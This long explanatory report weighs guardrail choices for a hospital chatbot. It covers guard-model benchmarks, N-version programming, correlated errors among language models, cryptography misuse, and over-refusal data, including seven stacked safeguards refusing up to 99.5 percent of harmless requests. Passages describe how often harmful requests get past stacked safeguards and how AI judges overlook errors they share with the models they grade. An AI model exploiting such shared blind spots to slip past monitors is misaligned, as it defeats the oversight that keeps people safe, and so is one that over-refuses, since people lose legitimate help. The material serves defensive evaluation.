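Specialised training may make guardrails worse at applying policies they weren't trained on. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, from one that permits nearly everything to one that forbids a picture of a kiss. Guardrails trained on a single policy did well on that policy but much worse on others, and sometimes lost the ability to follow instructions at all. Song and colleagues found that, on the same images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without specialised training, scored higher than all six specialised guardrails from other developers.

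Long policies are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can list exactly which rules a conversation has broken, using 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right 54 percent of the time when the rules were independent, and 35 percent when they had exceptions and conditions, such as "this rule does not apply if the user is a journalist". When the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terms that no model could have seen before, the figure was 13 percent.

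Those numbers overstate the problem for a hospital that only needs to know whether to block a message, because they measure whether a model gets every rule right. A model that judges 20 rules independently and gets each one right 97 percent of the time gets the whole list right only 54 percent of the time. The smaller version of *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for deployers' own policies, gave the right overall verdict in 89 percent of cases on a test that its developers made, and its scores held up on longer policies. Exceptions should worry a hospital more, because medical rules have many of them.

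### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests

Most of the new guard models in these papers came first on tests that their developers had written or had trained them on. This can happen without cheating, because training and test examples that come from the same process share patterns of wording and judgment, which a model can learn along with the task.

Song and colleagues tested models on policies like those in the training data and on held-out policies, so their results show how much this matters. The figures are accuracy rates, and guessing would score about 50 percent.

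| | Familiar policies | Held-back policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% |

On the held-back policies, the smaller trained model lost 25 points and the larger one lost 16. GPT-5.4, Gemini and the people did better on these policies, but most of the other general models did worse (Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.1 to 53.5 percent), so the policies may have been harder for many models. That could explain part of the trained models' losses. A deployer that chose by the left-hand column would pick the small trained model, but would do better with Gemini as soon as its rules changed. PolicyGuard lost only 2.5 points on new websites, presumably because they came with the same style of rule.

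Benchmark designers can accidentally give one model an advantage. In the first run by Waibl and colleagues, a tiny model from the French company Mistral caught 97 percent of harmful prompts and won easily. Another Mistral model had written 380 of the test prompts, so the researchers had a different model reword them. The tiny model's score then fell to 94 percent, while no other system's score moved much. Only about a third of the harmful prompts had changed, so the three-point overall drop means a drop of nearly nine points on the reworded ones. The tiny model had probably been picking up on the other Mistral model's writing style.

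Developers also train guard models on published tests. Li and colleagues trained theirs partly on ToxicChat, one of the public sets that OpenAI used to evaluate gpt-oss-safeguard. This is common, and it makes a high score on an old public set weak evidence about a new model. About 40 percent of the questions in the content moderation test by Waibl and colleagues came from existing safety datasets, which could favour any guard model trained on them. Mariaccia and colleagues kept most of their prompts private for this reason, as MLCommons does with half of its own, but this means outsiders cannot check the labels.

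Commercial interest is a simpler problem. Waibl and colleagues point out that a company that sells guardrails publishes one of the few other comparisons that include delay, and that the company's own products lead most categories.

### Traffic, upkeep and the full cost

None of these benchmarks uses a deployer's real traffic. Patients misspell drug names, switch languages mid-sentence and describe a heart attack as indigestion. Real traffic also has far fewer harmful messages than a test set. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, half of the examples are harmful, and a guardrail with their average precision and recall on social media rules would wrongly flag about 20 percent of the harmless ones. At the hospital's rate of one harmful message in 2,000, fewer than one alarm in 800 would be real. The share of real alarms should be higher in practice because the benchmark's harmless examples are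 deliberately difficult, but the hospital can measure the difference only by running a trial on its own messages. Waibl and colleagues also tested only single messages, not long conversations or agents.

Benchmark prices cover only a small part of what a guardrail costs. At the rates Waibl and colleagues measured, checking 100,000 replies a month would cost about $95 with GPT-5.2 and less than $10 with Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard figure applies only if the hospital pays for a graphics processor just while it is working, at about $2.40 an hour. Renting one around the clock would cost about $1,700 a month however few messages arrive, so GPT-5.2 would be much cheaper at this volume. Staff time probably costs more than running either model. Someone has to write the policy, label examples, investigate false alarms and repeat the tests after each change, and no benchmark here measures that work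 for either a shared or an in-house model.

Shared models still need upkeep, because a new version can be better on average and worse for a particular deployer. Kang and colleagues found that the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29 with the first version of Llama Guard to 61 with the fourth. But on rules drawn from European privacy law, the score fell from 64 with the second version to 6 with the fourth. A deployer that relied on the model for privacy and upgraded because of the higher average would have lost nearly all of that protection without getting an error message.

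## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail together

A deployer may accept a worse miss rate from its own filter because it expects the filter to fail on different messages than other deployers' filters do. For the hundred deployers under the square rule, in-house filters lost their advantage once the correlation between their misses exceeded about 0.21. Software engineers tested the same expectation about separately built programs in the 1980s.

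### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, with two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected. These methods work only if the versions rarely fail together.

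Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. To be included, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

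The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

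where *K* is the number of cases in which more than one program failed, *n* is the number of cases, and *P* is the probability of such a case if the programs fail independently. Chance alone would push *z* above 2.33 only one time in a hundred. The experiment gave 100.51.

Programs written in different places still failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have been expected to share about 0.3 failures across the million cases.

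Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and handled only one of those cases. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, they gave very similar answers.

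Hard cases can make two systems fail together even if their designers made no mistake in common. Suppose one message in ten is hard, and two filters each miss 82 percent of the hard messages and 2 percent of the others. Each filter then misses 10 percent overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, about 6.8 percent of all messages get past both, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent across all messages. The correlation between their misses is 0.64.

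### The reply from supporters of multi-version software

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no common development standards, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to a UCLA study with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

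In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs, 921,000 cases and a development method close to UCLA's. It also rejected independence. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Experience did not seem to help much in avoiding shared failures. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made faults that caused failures on some of the same inputs as those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

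Knight and Leveson still found a benefit from using separate versions. In their data, groups of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than single versions. But independent failures would have brought the rate down to about 0.000001, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40.

In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures. This suggests that a hospital can't count on its filter failing differently from others just because its own staff built it.

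Writing a program several times was expensive, so for a long time developers used the method mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with them again. If one language model writes every version, however, the versions may have even more in common than the 27 students' versions did.

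### Systems that share data or a base model

Two AI filters can also share training data or a base model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks). In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems with shared parts are more likely to all fail the same people, which they called the component-sharing hypothesis. To measure this, they divided the percentage of people whom every system fails by the percentage expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two filters each miss 10 percent of messages, and their failures are independent, about 1 percent of messages should get past both. If 3 percent do, the ratio is 3.

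They first tested the effect of shared training data, using credit and census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew. Average error rates were almost identical in both conditions, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

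The results for shared base models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. The hypothesis predicted that models adapted from the same base model would have more failures in common than models trained from scratch on the photographs, but they had fewer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the base model's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the photograph collection.

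Shared failures also depended on how the base model was adapted. Developers can leave it unchanged and train a small classifier on its output, or they can fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights. The small classifiers shared more failures than the fine-tuned models in both the image and text experiments. But the number of shared weights predicted shared failures poorly. A method that left 99.92 percent of the weights unchanged led to about as many shared failures as fine-tuning all of them. The text experiments are weaker evidence because each task used different texts, so Bommasani and colleagues could only compare how the models treated men and women as groups.

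These base models were far smaller than current ones, and none of the tasks involved guardrails. Still, the experiments suggest that two hospitals should worry about using the same small set of examples, even if they start from different models.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of language models had given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

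More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which companies made them. On the smaller leaderboard, two models agreed about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 13 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company or a shared architecture (the basic design of the model) mattered more than accuracy. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong.

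Sometimes a connection between models is not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

The 60 percent figure does not apply to filters that answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Such a filter has one possible wrong answer for any input, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. A deployer's risk depends on how often both are wrong, which the figure does not measure.

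A hiring simulation in the same paper is closer to the problem. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been about 0.3 percent if every firm had ranked people at random, and 75 percent if all had used the same ranking. Using different models therefore left fewer applicants without an interview than one shared model would have, but far more than independent rankings would have. Some of the overlap was reasonable, because an applicant without the right skills should do badly under any good ranking.

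Similar errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated the less accurate ones because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A hospital that uses an AI model to grade its filter could therefore overlook messages that the model and the filter both get wrong.

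### Why different providers are not enough

Choosing models from different companies makes a deployer's filters more independent, but less so than the number of companies suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with only two possible answers, so its results are easier to apply to filters. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for separate runs of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families.

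They convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the actual number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten copies of one model count as about 1.4 independent models, and ten models with a correlation of 0.40 count as about 2.2. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.40 would count as no more than 2.5.

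Part of the similarity comes from preference training, a late stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. For one open model, this stage raised the correlation between runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. A deployer that builds its filter on a finished chatbot model inherits whatever similarity this stage added. However, the runs differed only through random variation in their answers, while two deployers' filters would also differ in their training. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

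The correlation was higher still for forecasts of real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". This probably overstates the similarity, because some of the correlation comes from scoring the models against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned nothing in common.

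Citing the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, call company and architecture labels "weak proxies" for independence. They looked for a better one in the models' own writing. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts, and then used a file compressor to compare them. If two answers have patterns in common, a compressor that has processed one needs less space for the other. With *C*(*x*) as the compressed size of answer *x*, and *xy* as the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

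[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Tieman and Markou also shuffled the characters within each answer to estimate how much of the distance came from the mix of characters and how much from their order. They then compared the part due to order with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. A measure of shared errors, where zero is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of model pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference to shared errors.

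The method is practical because it needs only the models' outputs. But the relationship was modest, and it reversed without the shuffling step. A deployer could use the measure to decide which models to test first, but would still have to test them as filters.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose formula for joint misses appeared earlier, made the most direct measurement of whether guardrails fail together. In August 2026 they reported tests of seven safeguards around a small open model. The safeguards included a guard model, two classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse harmful requests. For each safeguard, they recorded which of 100 harmful requests got past it, and they repeated the whole test three times.

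They compared the lists of successes using a correlation, φ. They also ran the test three times with no safeguard. Those lists had an average φ of 0.620, because the test tended to succeed on the same requests each time. The φ for two safeguards would have to exceed 0.620 before it could count as evidence of a shared weakness.

No pair clearly exceeded the three-comparison average of 0.620. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five of them were above the average, but by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons themselves differed from one another by up to 0.094. The safeguards were not independent, since independence would have put φ near zero, but Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell whether any of the overlap came from the safeguards themselves.

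Much of the association came from the requests themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ for these pairs fell 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. Hard messages have the same effect in the example with two filters. On a second model, which refused harmful requests more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34 percent of the association.

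The pairs that included the guard model had a φ of at most 0.11. This low correlation may reflect how rarely the guard model failed rather than diversity, since it let through only 3 percent of attempts in this test. In a second kind of test it let through 19 percent, so correlations measured with one kind of test may not hold for another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested the safeguards together. With the guard model left out, 57 percent of attempts got past the other six, compared with the 47 percent expected from their individual results. The strongest of the six had let through 65 percent on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only about 7 points. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

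The cost in false refusals was much larger. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two sets of harmless requests:

| Share of harmless requests refused | 100 requests | 400 other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction from the requests that each safeguard refused alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if the safeguards had refused independently | 81% | 97% |
| All seven together | 83% | 99.5% |

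On the first set, the safeguards often refused the same harmless requests, so together they should have refused only 60 percent. The complete system refused 83 percent, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The total was higher than predicted because the safeguards affected one another. Two of the seven change the model's input or how it produces its answer.

Both sets contain harmless requests chosen to test whether a system refuses too much, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower. The two models date from 2023 and were tested on single messages, so the exact numbers may not apply to a current system. The experiment still shows why adding up separate test results is unsafe.

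If hard messages cause most shared failures, building another text filter in-house will not remove those failures. When a patient asks "Can I take two?", the message contains too little information for any filter that reads only the text. A check that also has access to the patient's prescription is more likely to classify the message correctly, whether the check is shared or built in-house.

### How a deployer could measure independence

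An in-house filter may add little diversity if the hospital fine-tunes it from the same base model as the shared filter, especially if both are trained on many of the same public examples. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared filters that different deployers fine-tuned from one base model. Bommasani and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can reduce shared failures. The hospital therefore has to measure how much the two filters' failures overlap.

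Some industries cannot test whether separately built systems fail independently. In commercial aviation, a critical system must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Guardrails fail often enough to make the test possible.

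The hospital would start with a set of harmful messages that clinicians have labelled, and run every candidate filter on the same messages. It should first set each filter's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, because a filter that blocks nearly everything would otherwise look like an ideal partner. With invented results for 1,000 harmful messages, the comparison might look like this:

| | In-house filter from the same base model | Filter built in a different way |
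|---|---|---|
| Missed by the shared filter | 60 | 60 |
| Missed by the second filter | 100 | 150 |
| Expected to be missed by both, if independent | 6 | 9 |
| Actually missed by both | 45 | 20 |
| Share of the shared filter's misses that the second catches | 25% | 67% |

The in-house filter is more accurate on its own, but the other is the better addition, so a hospital that compared only individual miss rates would choose the wrong filter.

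The number of misses limits how precisely the catch rate can be measured. With 60 misses by the shared filter, a measured catch rate of 25 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 16 to 37 percent. The imaginary hospital receives about 50 harmful messages a month, so a filter that misses 6 percent of them would take 20 months of live traffic to miss 60, and staff would have to read unflagged messages to find them. The hospital would probably have to write most of its test messages or pool examples with other hospitals.

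Clinicians could also rate how hard each message is before anyone runs the filters. If the overlap mostly disappears among messages of similar difficulty, the hospital needs better information or human review. If it remains, the filters may share a weakness, and a different base model or training data might help.

The test should include the chatbot with no filter. On Alotaibi and Ahmed's second model, one safeguard blocked 514 of 800 test prompts but changed hardly any outcomes, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. Tests that involve randomness also need several repetitions. After two runs on that model, none of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded the level measured without safeguards. A third run lowered that level from 0.504 to 0.304, and eight pairs were then above it.

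Finally, the hospital should test the complete system on harmful and harmless messages, with the filters in the order it will use. It should test ordinary patient messages separately from deliberate attempts to get past the filters, because two filters may overlap much more on one than on the other. An update to either filter can change the overlap, so the hospital would have to rerun the same tests after each update.

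## What measurements of deployed cryptography show

A hospital can test its filters before patients use them, but released software also fails in ways nobody tested for. Researchers have looked for such failures in cryptography by examining thousands of apps and hundreds of published security flaws. Some companies make mistakes when they design their own encryption, others call a sound library incorrectly, and sometimes the library itself has a flaw. The researchers counted different things in each case, so their numbers should be compared with care.

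### Home-made encryption in popular apps

Most websites and apps protect data in transit with TLS, the standard protocol behind "https" addresses. It sets up a fresh key for each connection and lets the app check the server's certificate. *WireWatch* (Wang, Knockel and colleagues, 2025) measured how many Android apps use something else.

Their program installs an app on a real or simulated phone, then either works through its screens systematically or presses buttons at random while recording what the app sends over the network. It then looks for messages with high entropy, meaning that their bytes look random. The usual measure is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of bytes with each of the 256 possible values. Well-encrypted data comes close to the maximum of 8, while English text scores much lower because some letters are far more common than others. Compressed data also looks random,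 so the messages it finds may not be encrypted. The program groups similar messages, which probably come from the same protocol, and the researchers analyze the most common protocols by hand. The program backs out of login pages, so it can miss encryption that an app uses only after someone signs in.

*The widespread popularity of insecure proprietary network encryption in the Android ecosystem* (2026), a Real World Crypto conference summary, reports tests of 882 popular apps from Google Play and 817 from the Mi Store, which the phone maker Xiaomi runs for mainland China. In these tests, 47.6 percent of the Mi Store apps (about 389) sent data with home-made encryption and no other protection, compared with 3.5 percent of the Google Play apps (about 31).

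The researchers then studied the 18 most common protocols, from nine families. According to the security news site CyberInsider, someone on the network could decrypt data from eight of the nine. According to the conference summary, an attacker could read seven just by listening. The weak protocols affected 26.9 percent of the Mi Store apps, or about 220.

They came from large companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Home-made encryption was most common in the most popular apps, appearing in 67.2 percent of those with more than a billion downloads and 40.8 percent of those with fewer than 50 million. Citizen Lab (2024), a research group at the University of Toronto, had found similar problems in Chinese keyboard apps that send keystrokes to a server. Apps from eight of nine vendors had flaws that let an attacker read everything a user typed, in most cases just by listening to network traffic.

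### One key in every copy

Citizen Lab's *Network Security Issues in RedNote* (2025) describes one of these flaws in detail. RedNote is a Chinese social media app with about 300 million users. Some versions contained an SDK (a ready-made package of code) from NEXTDATA that checks phones for signs of fraud. The SDK downloads a list of files to look for on the phone and patterns to search for inside them. The list is encrypted twice, once with DES and once with AES, but every copy of the app uses the same two keys. Anyone who downloads RedNote can find the keys in its code and write a new list that other people's phones will accept.

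An attacker who controls the network, such as the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi, can therefore make the phone search any file that RedNote can read. The phone encrypts its answer with a different method, which the researchers could not easily break, but each match makes the answer longer, so its length reveals how many matches there were. In a demonstration, the researchers sent 65,536 patterns, designed so that the number of matches would equal a number stored on the phone, and worked out that number from the length of the reply.

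AES gave no protection here because every user had the key. The package was also a shared component. CyberInsider reports that apps commonly got their weak protocols from SDKs of this kind, which many developers had bundled into their products. Wide use of an SDK does not mean it has survived years of public attack, as AES has, though a developer who adopts one may assume that so many other companies can't be wrong.

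Moving to a standard protocol doesn't always solve the problem either. A second package in RedNote, from the analytics company MobTech, sent details of users' phones using home-made encryption with another fixed key. After Citizen Lab reported this, the package switched to TLS in most versions of the app but did not check the server's certificate, so an attacker could still pose as the server. In the WireWatch sample, 49.1 percent of the Mi Store apps failed to check certificates properly. Wang said in an interview with Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that about half of the companies fixed the flaws her team reported.

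### Sound libraries used badly

In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined entries filed under "cryptographic issues" from January 2011 to May 2014 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They removed 68 that did not fit, mostly flaws that let an attacker crash a program without weakening its encryption. Of the remaining 269, 46 (17 percent) were in cryptographic libraries and 223 (83 percent) were in applications.

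| Mistake | In libraries | In applications |
|---|---|---|
| Data never encrypted | 0 | 79 |
| Certificates or signatures poorly checked | 0 | 42 |
| Weak or outdated cipher | 2 | 35 |
| Key written into the program | 1 | 25 |
| Errors in the logic of authentication | 10 | 22 |
| Predictable random numbers | 7 | 18 |
| Weak keys | 6 | 2 |
| Errors in the logic of encryption | 5 | 0 |
| Secrets leaked through timing and similar clues | 15 | 0 |

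Lazar and colleagues describe the 83 percent as misuse of libraries, but in 79 of those cases the programmers had not encrypted the data. These programmers resemble the students who stored passwords as plain text because nobody had asked them to do otherwise. Without those cases, bugs in the libraries themselves account for 46 of 190 flaws, or 24 percent.

Both percentages count flaws, not the people they affect. A flaw in an application usually affects one product, while a flaw in a library affects every product that uses it. Hundreds of software packages, for example, depended on GnuTLS, which had checked certificates incorrectly for more than ten years. If each library flaw reached an average of five applications, the 46 library flaws would have affected more applications than the other 223. Lazar and colleagues concluded that better ways to prevent flaws in protocol libraries would do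 the most good, although application mistakes were far more common.

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) analysed 11,748 apps that used Android's cryptography functions, drawn from 145,095 they downloaded from Google Play in 2012. Their tool traced the code backwards from each call to these functions to see where the key and other inputs came from. If the key could come only from a value in the program, anyone with a copy of the app could find it. The tool checked six rules, including one against such keys, and 10,327 apps (88 percent) broke at least one.

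The most common violation came from a bad default. When a programmer requested AES without specifying a mode, Android's library used the weak ECB mode, as PyCrypto does. This happened in 5,656 apps, nearly half of the sample, while only 2,000 specified ECB explicitly. A safe default would have helped many of them, but only 3,033 apps broke the ECB rule and no other. Even if no app had used ECB, 62 percent of the sample would still have broken a rule.

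Egele and colleagues also followed a password manager through two years of changes. The first versions used ECB and put two random bytes in front of each password so that identical passwords would encrypt differently. Two bytes have only 65,536 possible values, and in ECB they change only the first block. The developer then switched to a better mode but gave it a fixed starting value. Later versions chose the starting value at random, but used a random number generator not designed for security. The developer clearly cared about security and kept improving the program, but each new version still had a flaw.

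### Misuse that spreads through shared code

*CRYPTOGUARD* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) checked 6,181 Android apps and traced about 95 percent of the cryptographic problems it found to libraries that developers had packaged with their own code. Some of those libraries came from Google, Facebook and Tencent.

Egele and colleagues found AdMob, Google's advertising package, in 36 percent of the apps they studied. AdMob encrypted the phone's location with AES, in a suitable mode and with a random starting value, but it used the same key in every copy. This one mistake by AdMob's programmers therefore affected all of those apps, including those whose own programmers knew how to use AES.

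The 95 percent figure probably counts the same mistake once for every app that contains it. If so, it reflects how far mistakes spread and is little help in estimating how often programmers make them. Egele and colleagues were more interested in the programmers, so they excluded apps whose only cryptography was in certain well-known libraries.

Misuse of guardrails could spread in the same way. Suppose a software company sells hospitals a package that connects their chatbots to a guard model, but the package sends the guard model only the chatbot's answers, without the patients' questions. Every hospital that installs the package will misuse the guard model. Choosing different guard models would not help, because the mistake is in the code that calls them.

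### How many of the alarms are real

Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, ran a program that detects cryptography misuse on 489 open-source projects. It classed 85 percent of the uses of Java's cryptography functions as wrong and found only two projects with no misuse. The researchers checked 1,280 of the results by hand and rejected 6 percent. However, they relied partly on the detector's own rules, and code can break a rule without putting anyone at risk. A detector can recognise a risky pattern, but it usually can't determine what the code is for.

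They also contacted the maintainers of 216 projects, of whom 140 replied. Forty-six objected that the code had nothing to do with security. Many of these used MD5 or SHA-1, a similar outdated function, to detect damaged files or create identifiers. One used SHA-1 because the standard for WebSocket, a way for browsers and servers to exchange messages, requires it. Only seven maintainers agreed to fix the problem. Some of the others may have misjudged the danger, since 32 were unsure what the problem was or how anyone could exploit it. Five said the mistake was in a library and asked the researchers to report it there.

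Detectors also make plain errors. A program may fetch its key from a settings store under the name "pass.key", and a simple detector will mistake the name for the key. Rahaman and colleagues added steps to remove such false alarms, which cut the number of alarms for eight of their rules by 76 percent on large Java projects and 80 percent on Android apps. Some of the 3,644 apps that Egele and colleagues flagged for fixed keys may therefore have been flagged wrongly. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, point out that studies reporting misuse in 87 to 96 percent of Android apps did not check whether their findings were valid or serious.

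Trying to attack the apps is more informative. The team behind Crylogger, a detector that monitors an app's cryptography while the app runs, reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that 14 were vulnerable, although some of the attacks would first require extra control over the phone. If half of the apps flagged by Egele and colleagues were also vulnerable, that would be 44 percent of their sample. This is only a rough guess, because with a sample of 28 the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and the two groups tested different apps with different tools.

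### Flaws inside the libraries

Specialists write the most widely used cryptographic libraries, but they still make mistakes. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) collected 312 publicly listed vulnerabilities (CVE entries) from 2010 to 2020 for eight libraries. Only 27.2 percent were cryptographic mistakes, while 37.2 percent were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Heartbleed, which let attackers read the memory of web servers, was one of the memory errors.

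*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), the published version, sorts the flaws differently. Mistakes in cryptographic design and implementation make up 27.5 percent, and a further 19.4 percent are side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as how long a calculation takes. In libraries written in C and C++, memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 percent of the flaws. This figure is higher than the earlier one, probably because it includes flaws that a memory error only made worse.

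Years of public attempts to break AES do not protect the ordinary code around it. In the 2021 version of their study, Blessing and colleagues estimated that OpenSSL gained at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines of code added. New code in cryptographic libraries introduced vulnerabilities at up to three times the rate of new code in the other kinds of software they studied. Part of that difference may be because more people search cryptographic libraries for flaws. Still, the finding gives a hospital some reason to prefer a simple guardrail package to one with dozens of features it will never use.

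The flaws also lasted a long time. The 2021 version measures a flaw's exploitable life from the release of the first affected version to the release of a fix, and the median was 4.18 years. Users who installed the fix late were exposed for longer. The estimate covers only three libraries, because CVE entries often list the affected versions incorrectly or not at all. But it suggests that a flaw can survive for years in code that millions of people depend on. The weakness in Rainbow also survived for years, while few people were studying it.

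These results also show that the 17 percent of flaws Lazar and colleagues found in libraries understates the libraries' share. Their sample contained only flaws filed as cryptographic issues, so it left out Heartbleed and most other memory errors. If cryptographic mistakes are about 27 percent of all library flaws, the 46 library flaws they counted imply roughly 170 of all kinds. The libraries' share would then rise to about 43 percent. That figure is a crude estimate because the two groups classified flaws differently.

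### Safe defaults that developers overrode

Safe defaults worked well in the laboratory experiments with programmers, and Google has since tried them on a far larger scale. Many Android apps used to contain their own code for checking certificates, and some of it accepted any certificate. Google introduced the Network Security Configuration, a settings file that lets developers adjust how an app handles connections without writing such code. An app with no special needs can keep the default settings. Google also began screening apps for unsafe certificate checks before allowing them on Google Play.

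Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 99,212 custom settings files from about 1.3 million apps. Nearly nine in ten of the apps with custom settings were less secure than they would have been with the default. But developers who change the default are more likely to have a reason to weaken it, such as an old server that does not support TLS. More than 90 percent of all the apps had no custom settings, so the default may have protected many apps whose developers never thought about it, although an app that keeps the default can still contain unsafe code.

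Rahaman and colleagues found unsafe certificate checks in apps that had apparently passed Google's screening. Google seemed to screen only for obvious cases, such as a check that always returns "true".

Hospitals will have reasons to override a guardrail's defaults too. If a filter produces a thousand false alarms a month, staff may raise its threshold until the alarms stop and never revisit the setting. A shared guardrail could make this less likely by recording every change that weakens the default and reminding someone to review it after a set time.

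### Hidden code and different app stores

None of these datasets directly compares the risk of home-made cryptography with that of a shared library. Blessing and colleagues did not study home-made cryptography, despite the title of their first paper. They reason that if specialists make so many mistakes, other programmers should not expect to do better.

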